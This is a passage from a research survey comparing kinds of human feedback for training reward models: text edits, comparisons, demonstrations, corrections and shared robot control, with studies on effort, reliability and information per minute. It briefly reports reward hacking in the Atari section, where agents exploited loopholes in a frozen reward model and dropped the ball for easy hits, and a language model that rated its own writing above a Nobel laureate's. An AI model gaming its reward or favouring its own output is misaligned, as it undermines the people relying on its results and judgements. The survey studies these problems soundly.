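Edit distance doesn't measure importance either. In the meeting example, deleting "I hope this message finds you well" removes seven words, while correcting "Tuesday" to "Thursday" replaces one. A penalty based on edit distance would be seven times as large for the greeting as for the wrong day. Treating the edited version as preferred to the original avoids this mistake, but doesn't show which change mattered more.

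An unedited draft is as ambiguous as the lack of a takeover, because the user may never have read it. Suppose half of all drafts contain an error, and users correct every error in the drafts they read. If they read every draft, all the unedited ones are correct. If they read only half, a third of the unedited drafts contain errors.

The cost reading gives an unread draft the best possible score, and supervision trains the policy to repeat it, errors included. The preference reading provides no training signal, because the draft and the final version are identical. The preference reading is therefore the safest when many drafts may be unread, although it also discards approval from labellers who read a draft and left it unchanged.

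### The pull of the draft

Even a careful editor may accept wording or a structure that they wouldn't have chosen. This effect, called anchoring, would make an edited response resemble the model's draft more than the editor's preferences justify. In Misra and colleagues' theory, strong anchoring corresponds to a low γ, since the editor seldom reaches the best response from a poor draft.

A model that NVIDIA trained on human edits often returned drafts unchanged. Wang and colleagues suspect that it had learned to copy because the edits kept most of the original text. They had excluded drafts that most annotators rated "perfectly helpful", which left nothing to improve, or "not helpful", which would have needed a complete rewrite. Many of the remaining drafts may have needed only small changes, so the amount of text kept doesn't prove anchoring.

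Indirect evidence suggests that models influence the people who work with them. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite experiments in which people who used language models produced ideas that were more detailed but less distinct from other people's, and felt less responsible for them. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a study of the economic value of AI, collected work that experts did with and without AI. It used the unaided work as its main reference, partly because that work didn't depend on a particular model or way of working with one.

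These findings don't measure how far a draft shifts an editor's final text. To find out, researchers could give several editors different drafts for the same prompt, ask others to write without a draft, and compare the results. If the edited versions stayed close to their drafts while the unaided responses resembled each other, the drafts probably caused the differences between the edited versions.

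A labeller who writes before seeing a draft avoids this influence, but that advantage matters less if the labeller's response is worse than the model's.

### Can labellers still write better responses?

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) compared 28 trained writers, nearly all from master's programmes in creative writing, with three language models. The writers and the models wrote passages of 200 to 450 words, each in the style of one of 50 acclaimed authors. The writers and 131 members of the public then judged pairs of passages without knowing who or what had written them.

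When the models worked only from instructions and examples, the expert judges preferred the human passage in 82.7% of pairs. After the researchers fine-tuned models on each author's complete works, the experts preferred the AI passage in 62% of pairs. Imitating the trained writers' passages would probably have made the fine-tuned models worse at this task. Human examples were still valuable when they came from better writers than those available to hire, since the models had improved by learning from published books.

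The public preferred the AI passages in both conditions. In their explanations, they tended to mention clarity and flow, while experts discussed narrative voice, imagery and sentence structure. The closely related *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) estimated that fine-tuned AI had a 70% chance of being preferred for writing quality by general readers and a 58% chance by trained ones.

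This suggests that passive observation can take skill, because comparisons can't teach a reward model distinctions that the labellers don't notice. A reward model trained on the public's choices would have favoured the prompted models' passages, which experts mostly considered worse.

Professional work shows a similar shift. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) collected tasks, such as preparing documents, slides and spreadsheets, from 44 occupations. The experts who supplied them had an average of 14 years' experience, and a task took about seven hours. In blind comparisons on 220 of these tasks, the best model's work was as good as or better than the expert's 47.6% of the time. In updated results for newer models, this rose to about 74%.

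These figures weaken the case for asking people to write every training example from scratch. If a model's first attempt is usually as good as an expert's, the expert can contribute more by choosing between attempts or repairing the remaining faults. In the 2025 tests, GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors, which someone could fix without redoing the analysis. Other models more often failed to follow instructions, which may require much more rewriting. The tasks were self-contained and came with full instructions, so the figures don't show that models can replace experts at an entire job.

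Editing isn't always quicker. *Joules-to-GDP* notes that experts using AI can take longer on individual tasks than experts working alone, counting set-up, waiting, review and correction. Different people did each task with and without AI, so the difference in time on any one task may partly reflect who did it.

### Judging long and expert work

Judging also becomes harder as models take on longer tasks. In Patwardhan and colleagues' tests, each comparison took an expert more than an hour on average, and experts agreed 71% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed 73% of the time when judging responses to everyday prompts. The tasks were too different to compare these rates directly, but expertise and more time evidently didn't remove disagreement.

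One of these comparisons may convey little information, as a simple model illustrates. Suppose one piece of work in each pair really is better, and each expert independently picks it with the same probability. Agreement of 71% then implies that each expert is right about 82% of the time. If each piece was equally likely to be better beforehand, an expert's choice carries about 0.33 bits of information about which is better. The experts also wrote detailed justifications, which could convey far more, but a reward model trained only on their choices would not use them.

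Meta considered human annotation largely impractical for long documents because reading them was slow and tedious, so it relied mainly on earlier versions of Llama 3 to write questions, answers and summaries. An editor would have faced the same difficulty, since checking a summary also requires reading the document.

Developers can also pass some of the judging to models. Patwardhan and colleagues trained an automated grader that agreed with human experts 66% of the time, five percentage points below the rate at which experts agreed with one another, although the researchers don't consider it a full substitute for experts. General-purpose models were much less reliable at judging literary quality. In one of Chakrabarty and colleagues' examples, a language model rated its own paragraph above one by the Nobel laureate Annie Ernaux, citing the clarity and emotional depth of its own.

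## How much effort does each form demand, and how is it measured?

Kaufmann and colleagues rank judging behaviour at the low end of effort, sharing control in the middle and producing behaviour at the top. A labeller who taps the better of two robot clips after four seconds therefore ranks the same as an expert who spends an hour choosing between two reports, because both only judge. The ranking treats effort as a single quantity, but effort can include time, mental workload, physical work, and the skill or training labellers need before they start. A form of feedback can require little of one and a lot of another.

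### Measuring the four costs

| Cost | Common measures |
|---|---|
| Time per response | Seconds from seeing the question, or starting the task, to submitting an answer |
| Mental workload | A questionnaire, or reaction time on a second task done at the same time |
| Physical work | A questionnaire rating, the force applied, or the number of clicks and keystrokes |
| Skill and training | Hours of practice needed, or the share of attempts that are usable |

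The usual questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). After a task, people rate its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, how hard they worked, how frustrated they felt and how well they think they did. Some researchers average the six ratings, and others give more weight to those that mattered most in the task. An average can hide a serious problem, because someone who rates physical demand at 80 out of 100 and everything else at 10 scores only 22 overall.

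Workload scales also differ between studies. People rated their workload from 1 to 20 in *COBALT* (2026), a study of controlling robots by smartphone, and from 1 to 7 in *How Should We Teach Robots?* (2026), whose ratings left out time pressure. Scores are therefore best compared within a study.

Studies that measure effort by time differ in which time they count. *Time Is Effort* (2025) measures overall effort by the time an editor takes to correct a text. *Adaptor* (2026), a study of assisted remote control, counts only the time in which a person is actively giving input. By that method, someone who watches a robot for an hour and steers it for 20 minutes is counted as working for 20 minutes.

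Practice is easy to leave out when measuring effort. Operators in the *Adaptor* tests who controlled the robot entirely by hand scored 38 with 30 minutes of practice, 62 with an hour and 83 with two hours. If a labeller practises for two hours and then records ten minutes of demonstrations, most of the time goes on practice.

### Why the number of labels misleads

Researchers often report how many responses they collected instead of how much effort those responses took. Coroiu and colleagues reviewed 20 studies of robots learning from human feedback. Eight reported the number of responses, and five measured mental workload.

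In *Leveraging Human-In-The-Loop Demonstrations in Reinforcement Learning for Digital Twin-Driven Robot Flexibility* (2026), one operator used virtual reality to demonstrate a movement that had to reach its goal within five seconds without hitting anything. Only 10 of 230 attempts succeeded. Collecting them took 35 minutes, an average of three and a half minutes per successful demonstration, and yielded less than a minute of movement in total. Christiano and colleagues' contractors needed three to five seconds per comparison, so 35 minutes would be enough for 420 to 700 comparisons.

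The standard for accepting a demonstration also affects how much effort it takes. The same operator rated the workload at 60.8 for complete demonstrations and 46.7 for partial ones that never reached the goal. Policies trained on either set succeeded in 83% to 100% of tests on average, so requiring complete demonstrations may have been unnecessary. The workload ratings come from one person in one session.

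Successful demonstrations vary widely in length. The 18 participants in *COBALT* took an average of 10 seconds to show a robot lifting an object and 78 seconds to show two arms transporting an object.

### Judging or demonstrating?

In *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans*, Koppol, Admoni and Simmons (2021) asked 72 participants to each give four kinds of feedback in a simulated lunar lander task, where the lander had to touch down upright between two flags. Participants flew the lander themselves with the keyboard, compared two videos of flights, gave single flights a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and used a slider to mark the best part of a flight. They answered five questions of each kind, with the four kinds in a balanced order.

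| Feedback | Time per response | Rated mental effort | Order of preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flying the lander | Less than a comparison | Less than marking | 1st |
| Comparing two flights | More than flying or a thumbs-up or -down | More than a thumbs-up or -down, less than marking | 2nd |
| Thumbs-up or -down | Less than a comparison | Less than comparing or marking | 3rd |
| Marking the best part | Longest | Highest | 4th |

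Two of the three passive forms took longer than producing the behaviour. Participants were also more confident in their demonstrations than in their comparisons. Koppol and colleagues had expected feedback to become harder as the number of possible responses grew, which would make demonstrations the hardest because they have the most. To explain the difference, they suggest that people flying the lander don't consider every possible flight.

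Another 72 people gave the same four kinds of feedback on image captions. Typing a caption gave them the most confidence, but they preferred giving a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They again rated marking as the hardest, this time marking the parts of the image that justified a caption.

The study measured mental workload by participants' own ratings and by their reaction times, and the two measures disagreed. While they worked, participants had to press a key whenever a circle turned pink, and a slow reaction suggested that the main task was using up their attention. In the caption task, they reacted fastest during the marking that they rated hardest. In the lander task, they reacted more slowly when flying than when giving a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but didn't rate flying as significantly harder. Koppol and colleagues think the longer tasks may have given people more opportunities to respond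 to the circle.

Confidence was measured but accuracy was not, so a quick lander flight that ended in a crash could still look like low-effort feedback. Steering the lander with four keys is also much easier than guiding a robot arm with seven joints.

In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) compared the workload of judging a robot arm's behaviour with that of guiding an arm. Twelve people answered comparison questions about a simulated arm carrying a mug of coffee. The researchers compared these participants' workload ratings with those of 12 others, who had moved a real arm by hand in an earlier study, *Robots That Know What to Ask*. In both groups, the robot explained which part of the task it was unsure about.

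| NASA-TLX rating | Comparisons | Demonstrations by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Physical demand | 3.8 | 31.7 |
| All six ratings | 17.4 | 24.2 |
| All except physical demand | 20.1 | 22.7 |

Only the difference in physical demand was statistically significant, and it accounts for about two thirds of the overall gap. Comparisons spared people from moving the arm, but there was little sign that they reduced mental effort. With 12 people per group, the study could have missed a moderate difference. The demonstrators also had no time pressure, which may have kept their ratings low.

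### Judging or correcting?

The evidence on text fits the claimed order better. *Correct Me If You Can* (Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler, 2020) reports a study in which ten people, mostly translation students, worked on machine translations of talks. Each person marked the wrong words in 100 sentences and corrected another 100. Correcting a sentence took about five times as long as marking one, a difference of 42 seconds, which implies roughly 10 seconds for marking and 50 for correcting.

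The extra time spent on corrections produced more consistent feedback. When people saw the same sentences again, agreement between their first and second responses was 0.82 for corrections and 0.52 for markings, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The score compares the share of words they changed or marked each time, not which words they chose.

But people also corrected text that needed no correction. They left 26% of sentences untouched when marking and only 0.3% when correcting. A reward model that treats every edit as evidence of an error would rate the same translations much lower if people had corrected them rather than marked them.

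When participants could choose whether to mark or correct each sentence, they marked 62% of the sentences. Yet 60% of participants said afterwards that they generally preferred correcting, even though marking was quicker and therefore paid more per hour.

Long sentences took about six times as long to process as short ones, a slightly larger difference than the one between correcting and marking as forms of feedback.

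### Sharing control or producing everything?

*SAPS* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared full manual control of a robot arm with three ways of sharing control with a pretrained policy. In the takeover mode, the person's input replaced the policy's. In the fixed blend, the arm followed the average of the two. The adjustable blend gave the policy more control when its direction agreed with the person's. Fourteen people used a gamepad to put objects in drawers and place cups on plates in simulation, and 13 of them also stacked cups and took a pen out of a cup with a real arm.

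| Control | Workload, simulation | Workload, real arm | Success, simulation | Success, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person only | 49.0 | 53.8 | 44% | 35% |
| Takeover | 32.2 | 36.2 | 66% | 77% |
| Fixed blend | 53.1 | 38.5 | 44% | 64% |
| Adjustable blend | 31.1 | 41.2 | 75% | 67% |

Sharing control reduced workload in every case except the fixed blend in simulation. One of the simulated tasks required a long movement against the direction the policy tended to take, so people probably spent much of it counteracting the policy. Success at the tasks may also explain part of the reduction, because NASA-TLX includes frustration and people's ratings of their own performance.

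The policy succeeded only 8% of the time by itself, so an agent can make a task easier for a person without being able to finish it, provided it does some useful part of it. In the user study in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, people training robots with two existing methods could choose to correct only a segment of the motion. But after two demonstrations the robots were still so far from the intended task that participants kept demonstrating the whole task.

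Zhou and colleagues studied people operating a robot rather than training a reward model. In *BlenDAgger*, Smith, Sun and colleagues (2026) did collect training data, but for a policy that learns by imitation. Fourteen novices corrected a real robot arm as it put a can in a cupboard or scooped almonds into a bag. They finished faster when the arm blended their movements with the policy's than when they took full control, but the evidence on workload was inconclusive.

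Their corrections also varied in value, and a low-effort correction doesn't help if it makes the policy worse. On the almond task, training on the novices' full takeovers reduced the policy's success rate to 0%, while training on their blended corrections improved it. Both methods gained less from novices than from trained demonstrators.

### Interfaces that change the ranking

Workload can differ as much between two interfaces as between two forms of feedback. *DexDirect* (2026) compared three ways of demonstrating tasks with a robot arm and hand. Guiding the arm directly had an average workload of 2.01, while two remote-control systems scored 3.08 and 3.81. Guiding the arm took physical effort, but people did not have to translate their own movements into the robot's. Mental demand was 1.77 with direct guidance and 3.19 with the easier remote system.

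The workload of judging also depends on which questions people are asked. *CRED* (2026) describes a method that designs the scene as well as choosing which trajectories to compare. People compared trajectories under this method and two others, and the median workload was 1.83 with this method and 2.67 and 2.33 with the others. In Merker and colleagues' study, telling people which feature the robot was unsure about made comparisons easier and lowered workload (p = 0.002). It also improved the learned reward.

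Such explanations can narrow the feedback too much. In simulations where only one feature was in doubt, the learned reward improved at first and then got worse, because the answers no longer showed how to balance that feature against the others. One participant was similarly unsure how much to prioritise the named feature.

In *FARPLS*, Lyu, Das and colleagues (2024) built an interface to make comparing robot videos easier. They first watched 12 people compare 36 pairs of videos in which a robot arm moved a can. Participants struggled to decide what mattered and overlooked details such as a light collision with the table. They also lost focus, and one called the work "incredibly tedious".

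The interface begins with pairs that differ in many ways, to help people form their criteria. Buttons let labellers jump to important moments, such as a collision or the release of the can, and charts show whether a feature's value is unusually high or low. The program occasionally repeats a pair and suggests a break if the answer changes. Forty-two people labelled 115 pairs each, half with this interface and half with a plain one.

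| Measure | Plain interface | FARPLS |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer when a pair was repeated | 79% | 89% |
| Total labelling time | 1,350 seconds | 1,877 seconds |
| Mental difficulty, from 1 to 7 | 3.28 | 3.00 |
| Boredom, from 1 to 7 | 4.95 | 4.19 |

Labelling with FARPLS was less boring and more consistent than with the plain interface, but it took 39% longer and was not significantly less demanding. Labellers repeated their answers 79% of the time with the plain interface and 89% of the time with FARPLS. If one video in each pair really is better and labellers' mistakes are independent, they were right about 88% and 94% of the time, respectively. Each answer then gives about 0.47 bits of information with the plain interface and 0.68 bits with FARPLS, or 2.4 and 2.5 bits per minute.

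On this estimate, the gain in reliability roughly offset the extra time. The benefit would be larger if people using the plain interface consistently missed the same details, because repeating a question doesn't reveal that kind of error.

### When watching or reading takes most of the time

A person has to understand behaviour before judging it. Suppose a robot's task takes one minute. Comparing two attempts by watching them in turn takes two minutes, plus the time to decide. Watching one attempt and then spending 20 seconds moving a badly placed waypoint takes 80 seconds. Correcting is faster here because it requires watching only one video. Playing the videos side by side removes this advantage but makes details easier to miss. Jain and colleagues' user study didn't time re-ranking and correcting separately.

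Long documents raise the same problem. If a labeller takes five minutes to read a report and 20 seconds to answer a question about it, a single question takes 5 minutes 20 seconds, while six questions about the same report average 70 seconds per answer. But the questions need to cover different things, and a labeller who misunderstood the report may get all six wrong.

*Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) tested two interfaces for giving feedback on robot movements, one for comparing pairs and one for comparing groups. People used each interface for 21 minutes, and the group interface led to better policies in seven of ten sessions. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the group interface would do at least this well 17% of the time if the two were equally good.

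### Fatigue and difficult questions

Passive observation can become exhausting when there are many questions. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (Shankar, Ding and Gao, 2026), ten adults with partial or complete paralysis each watched videos and gave their preferences, in three ways, for how an assistive robot should behave while helping to prepare a meal.

| Method | Average time | Completed |
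|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire about the robot's settings | 4 min 10 s | All |
| Comments in their own words | 6 min 16 s | All |
| Comparing every pair of settings | 30 min (time limit) | 41 of 153 comparisons |

Each comparison took about 44 seconds, so all 153 would have taken nearly two hours. Participants became severely fatigued, and one who went straight from the comparisons to the easier commenting task was still tired during it. Comparing every pair is unusually demanding, and a learner that selected which pairs to compare could have needed fewer comparisons. Still, the study shows that people who may be unable to demonstrate a task can also find that judging it takes a lot of effort.

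Fatigue can make answers less informative by lowering β, the reliability of the labeller's choices. If two paths differ by one point of reward and the robot has no idea which is better, an answer carries 0.72 bits at β = 3 but only 0.16 bits at β = 1. If fatigue caused that drop, the robot would need more than four answers to learn as much as it had from one. Metz and colleagues include exhaustion in their description of the labeller's state, but a reward model with a fixed β can't account for it.

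Fatigue is hard to detect from speed alone. Lyu and colleagues' labellers became faster during the session, which could reflect practice or declining care. Repeating questions is a better check, although it takes some of the labeller's time.

A difficult question can have a similar effect on a labeller who isn't tired. Marking the best part of a 20-second flight to the nearest second allows 210 possible answers, so it could convey up to 7.7 bits, compared with one bit for a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. But Koppol and colleagues' participants were less confident about marking than about giving a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. If people place the ends of the segment almost arbitrarily, their answers convey much less than 7.7 bits.

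### Where the claimed order fails

The order holds best for physical work, because judging requires little movement and people who share control can leave some of the movement to the agent. The order is also plausible when the behaviour is short but takes hours of practice to produce.

Judging a task can take longer than performing it when the task is easy to perform but people have to watch long recordings to judge it, as with the lunar lander. Mental workload rises when judging means locating the exact part that was good, or when people share control with an agent that keeps steering the wrong way. A correction saves no effort over a demonstration if the agent's proposal is so poor that a person has to redo everything.

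None of these studies tested the whole ranking by effort on the same people. Koppol and colleagues didn't include corrections, Kreutzer and colleagues didn't ask anyone to translate from scratch, and Zhou and colleagues' participants didn't judge finished behaviour. A designer choosing between forms would learn more from a short pilot than from these studies, if the pilot measures the time per usable response, including practice and failed attempts, and repeats some questions to check reliability.

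## Which form should be used at which stage of training?

Researchers who combine forms of feedback usually start with demonstrations and refine the result with comparisons. OpenAI's labellers wrote responses before they ranked any, and many robots are trained in the same order. A demonstration can rule out many possible rewards at once, and it can also bring the agent to the point where its behaviour is worth judging. An agent may need only one of these benefits.

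### Demonstrations and comparisons in Atari games

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) added demonstrations to the comparison-based system that Christiano and colleagues had built a year earlier. An expert game tester recorded three to nine episodes of each of nine games. The researchers blanked out the score on the screen so the agent couldn't learn from it.

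The agent first learned to imitate the tester. It then played on its own, and a labeller compared 500 pairs of 1.7-second clips from its play. The system trained a reward model on these comparisons, then trained the agent on the demonstrations again with the reward model's scores attached. After that, the agent played for 50 million steps under the learned reward, while the labeller compared another 6,300 pairs at a gradually falling rate.

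The demonstrations kept influencing the policy after the imitation stage. The agent chose actions by estimating each one's value, the total reward it expected to follow. The tester's recordings stayed in its memory permanently, and training penalised the agent unless it valued the tester's action above every other action by at least 1. If it valued the tester's action at 5.0 and another at 4.6, the penalty would be 0.6.

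In some runs, the demonstrations also trained the reward model. The system matched each of the 1,000 clips in the first 500 pairs with a random clip of the tester's play and recorded the tester's clip as better. These 1,000 extra comparisons required no work from the labeller.

Most runs used a simulated labeller that compared clips by their true game score. The table gives average scores in six of the games after 6,800 such comparisons. The middle column includes the automatic comparisons.

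| Game | Comparisons only | Demonstrations and comparisons | The tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | No progress | 3,000 | 33,220 |
| Private Eye | No progress | 52,000 | 72,415 |
| Q\*bert | 5,800 | 14,000 | 89,210 |
| Breakout | 100 | 85 | 38 |
| Enduro | 1,600 | 1,200 | 641 |
| Seaquest | 1,000 | 500 | 74,374 |

Demonstrations helped most in games where an agent acting at random almost never scores. In Montezuma's Revenge, clips of such an agent give a labeller no reason to prefer one over another, so more comparisons don't help. A fifth of the recordings, typically a single episode, was enough to improve performance significantly. Adding about 1,000 comparisons to the demonstrations was enough to beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games.

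Ibarz and colleagues report that demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. At their rate of 750 comparisons an hour, labelling 6,800 comparisons would take about nine hours. The tester's recordings lasted 12 to 84 minutes per game at the speed they assumed for play. The saving is therefore plausible, but it is an estimate because no person labelled clips for the runs without demonstrations. It also leaves out the time the tester spent practising to become an expert.

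### Where the Atari recipe failed

The tester played Enduro badly, and the demonstrations held the agent back. Gradually removing the penalty for departing from the tester's actions improved the agent's play in Enduro but worsened it in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. How long an agent should imitate a demonstrator therefore depends on how good the demonstrator is, which a designer may not know in advance.

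The automatic comparisons had a similar weakness. Good Breakout players tunnel the ball behind the wall of bricks, but the tester never did, and labelling the tester's clips as better lowered the agent's score. In Private Eye, however, the automatic comparisons prevented the serious damage caused by adding ordinary comparisons to imitation.

In Seaquest, the agent controls a submarine that has to surface for air. It never learned to surface under any combination of feedback, because staying down and shooting gained it more reward than it lost when the game ended.

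Human labellers also introduced errors that the simulated labeller did not. Contractors' answers trained the agent about as well as simulated ones in most games, but clearly worse in three. In Pong and Breakout, contractors favoured hitting the ball over scoring points, so the agent sometimes dropped the ball to get an easy hit on the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, they marked down clips in which the character died, which the game doesn't penalise, and the agent became passive. They also made random mistakes in 5% to 10% of answers, enough to do real harm in Montezuma's Revenge.

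Comparisons need to continue throughout training, as they did in Christiano and colleagues' experiments. When Ibarz and colleagues trained a new agent on a finished reward model without further labels, the agent exploited loopholes in three games, and its predicted reward rose while its true score fell sharply.

### Starting a robot from one demonstration

A robot learner has far less data than an Atari agent, so it matters more how much each answer narrows down the reward. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, used demonstrations to form a belief about the reward weights, then chose comparisons to refine it. The belief after the demonstrations is

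$$P(w \mid \tau_1, \dots, \tau_n) \propto \exp\Big(\beta_D \sum_{i=1}^{n} w \cdot \varphi(\tau_i)\Big)$$

Here w is the list of weights, φ(τ) the features of trajectory τ, and β_D the rationality coefficient for demonstrations. The formula leaves out the sum over trajectories the person could have produced instead, so it favours weights that give the demonstrations a high score.

In simulations, one demonstration and 10 comparisons produced as accurate a reward as 30 comparisons alone for driving, 35 for landing a spacecraft and 20 for reaching with a robot arm. The demonstration therefore replaced 10 to 25 comparisons.

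Starting from three demonstrations instead of one improved learning for the lander and, at first, for driving, but slowed it for the arm. Palan and colleagues attribute the slowdown to lower-quality demonstrations on the arm, which is harder to control. Each demonstration adds to the exponent, so several poor ones can concentrate probability on the wrong weights. Comparisons then have to correct this before they can refine the estimate.

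A poor demonstration can still be a useful starting point for questions. In one version of the method, the robot showed the demonstration alongside two new trajectories and asked for a ranking of all three. The top-ranked trajectory then replaced the demonstration in the next question. This helped most when the demonstration was bad, because the robot could easily find something better.

Fifteen people tested the standard method on a real Fetch robot, which had to reach a goal without hitting a block or raising its arm too high. Each person trained it once with five demonstrations, and once with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. They rated the robot trained with both forms better at the task and preferred training it that way (p = 0.02 for each). They didn't find using both forms significantly easier, partly because the program took about 45 seconds to generate each comparison. No one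 trained the robot with comparisons alone, so the study shows that comparisons can replace some demonstrations, but not that people needed to demonstrate first.

### A proof about the order

Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2021) extended this method in *Learning reward functions from diverse sources of human feedback* and proved that collecting demonstrations before asking questions yields the most information. They call demonstrations "passive" because the robot waits while the person acts, although the labeller is active during a demonstration.

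Demonstrations should come before questions because a robot can adapt its questions to what it already knows, but can't control what an unprompted demonstration shows. Suppose the owner's demonstration will show how much clearance they want from the laptop but leave their preferred speed unclear. If the robot asks its one question afterwards, it can ask about speed and so learn both preferences. A robot that asks beforehand may ask about clearance instead, and the preferred speed will still be unclear after the demonstration.

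This reasoning holds only if the demonstration is the same whenever the person gives it. It may not be if people work out what they want by comparing options, or if a robot can choose the starting point of the demonstration it requests. The robot could then use a later demonstration to target a remaining uncertainty, as it does with a question. The result also concerns only the order of the feedback, not whether a demonstration is worth the time it takes or whether a robot needs one at all.

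### Letting the learner choose the form

A learner can also estimate the value of every available form before each request and pick the best. Jeon and colleagues tested this on gridworlds of 25 by 25 coloured tiles, where the reward depended on three colour values. In each of ten rounds, the learner requested either a demonstration between a chosen start and goal or a comparison of two routes, whichever it expected to leave fewer candidate rewards. The researchers averaged the results over 50 true rewards and measured regret on four grids not used in training.

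Demonstrations were the better choice early on because they ruled out many candidates at first, but their value soon levelled off. Comparisons worked more slowly but ruled out more in the end, so they were the better choice later. The learner that could use both ended with lower regret than one restricted to demonstrations, and needed fewer rounds to reach it than one restricted to comparisons.

The gains from demonstrations level off because an error-free demonstration shows only the best route. Candidate rewards with all the same best routes may still rank inferior routes differently, and a comparison can show which of two inferior routes is worse.

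The experiment supports the usual order only under favourable conditions. Jeon and colleagues treated every answer as correct and permanently discarded any reward that conflicted with it, so one mistake by a real labeller could have eliminated the true reward. Ghosal and colleagues' simulations suggest that demonstrations lose their early advantage when they are unreliable.

The selection rule also did not account for the labeller's time. It scored the two forms slightly differently, using the average number of candidates left for demonstrations and the worst case for comparisons. A comparison that splits the candidates 70 to 30 leaves 58% on average but 70% in the worst case, so the rule undervalued uneven comparisons.

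*INQUIRE* (Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues, 2023) let the learner request a demonstration, a correction, a comparison, or a yes-or-no judgement of one trajectory. The learner calculated the information gain of the best question of each type and asked the one with the highest. In three simulated tasks (a control problem, a lunar lander and arranging pizza toppings), it began with one demonstration and then asked mostly for comparisons. In a fourth task, which had no demonstrations, it requested corrections for the first 14 to 18 of its 20 questions and then switched to comparisons. The learner again started with forms that have many possible answers and then moved to narrower questions.

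On average, INQUIRE learned more accurate rewards than both learners restricted to one form and Palan and colleagues' method with three demonstrations. Its advantage was clearest when every question had to start from the same state. Repeated demonstrations from one state are nearly identical, so a learner that can switch form avoids wasting requests.

The comparison with Palan and colleagues' method doesn't isolate the benefit of flexibility, because the two methods also chose their questions differently. Palan and colleagues' method used volume removal, which has known faults, and INQUIRE used information gain. In three of the four tasks, INQUIRE largely followed a fixed pattern of one demonstration and then comparisons, so a fixed schedule that also used information gain might have done nearly as well. The simulated teacher also gave the best answer available to it, and Fitzgerald and colleagues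 note that real people's errors probably differ between forms.

### Information per minute

Time can be included by dividing the information gain of each possible request by its cost:

$$\text{information rate} = \frac{\text{expected information gain}}{\text{time the labeller needs}}$$

In the earlier example with two unknown weights, for clearance and speed, a perfectly reliable labeller provided 1 bit with a comparison, 1.31 bits with a correction and 2 bits with a demonstration. Suppose these take 10, 30 and 60 seconds respectively. These times are invented, and measured times vary widely between tasks and interfaces.

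| Form | Bits per answer, neither weight known | Bits per minute | Bits per answer, clearance weight known | Bits per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison (10 s) | 1 | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| Correction (30 s) | 1.31 | 2.6 | 1 | 2 |
| Demonstration (60 s) | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The demonstration is the best first request if we count information per answer, but the comparison gives three times as much information per minute, and two comparisons would reveal both weights in 20 seconds. Once the robot has learned the clearance weight, only one bit remains. All three forms can supply that bit, so the demonstration loses its advantage even per answer.

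The correction yields at least as much information per minute as the demonstration only if the robot changes its proposal. Suppose the robot has learned that the owner wants clearance. If it proposes a wide, fast path, the owner will either accept the path or slow it down, and either response reveals the speed weight. If it still proposes the close, fast path, an owner who wants a slow path can make either of two equally good changes, one of which an owner who wants speed would also make. The correction then carries only 0.31 bits, or 0.6 bits per minute, which is less than the demonstration carries.

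These rankings depend on the task and the labeller:

- With more unknown weights, a single perfect demonstration could reveal all of them, while a comparison would still provide at most one bit. At the times above, the demonstration would win with more than six unknown weights.
- A demonstration that took less than 20 seconds would win even with two. In Koppol and colleagues' lunar lander study, flying the lander was quicker than comparing two flights.
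- Unreliable labellers favour comparisons. At β = 2, the first answer provides about 5.2 bits per minute for a comparison, 2.3 for a correction and 0.65 for a demonstration.

INQUIRE uses a milder rule, dividing the gain by the logarithm of the cost. The researchers set costs of 20 for a demonstration, 15 for a correction, 10 for a comparison and 5 for a yes-or-no judgement. The logarithm reduced the fourfold difference between a demonstration and a judgement to a factor of about 1.9. With costs included, the learner asked for more yes-or-no judgements and, on average, learned more for a given total cost than the other methods.

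With the invented times in seconds, this rule would put the demonstration first, at 0.49, ahead of the comparison at 0.43 and the correction at 0.39. The order also depends on the unit of time. In minutes, the demonstration's time would be 1, and the logarithm of 1 is zero, so the rule would divide by zero. Dividing by the time itself avoids this problem and fits the usual aim of learning as much as possible from an hour of someone's time.

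Neither rule accounts for how a demonstration helps the policy. The two-weight example assumes that the robot can already produce every path it might need to show. The Atari agent couldn't do this in Montezuma's Revenge, and quick comparisons of useless clips didn't help it improve. An agent that can't yet produce varied behaviour may need a demonstration even if comparisons look better per minute.

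### Where corrections fit

Corrections are more useful once the agent gets most of the behaviour right, which is why people in Mehta and Losey's user study kept giving demonstrations to poorly trained robots.

Jeon and colleagues illustrate such a sequence with a robot arm that has to balance efficiency against its distance from a person and a table. A designer first wrote a reward function that worked in two training scenes. Many other rewards would have produced the same motions there, but some brought the arm too close to the person or the table in new scenes. The designer then improved one inefficient path and answered one comparison. After that, every remaining reward produced the right motion in all four scenes. The researchers picked the steps by hand and assumed perfect answers, so the example shows how the forms can complement each other but doesn't establish how often they will.

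### Using every form at once

A system can also learn from all its feedback at once instead of in stages. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* compared six types: ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions and comparisons of descriptions. A description gave a reward value to a cluster of similar states and actions instead of to one trajectory. A program simulated 10,000 pieces of each type in each of ten environments, including walking robots and highway driving. The researchers trained a separate reward model on each type, then used the reward models to train agents.

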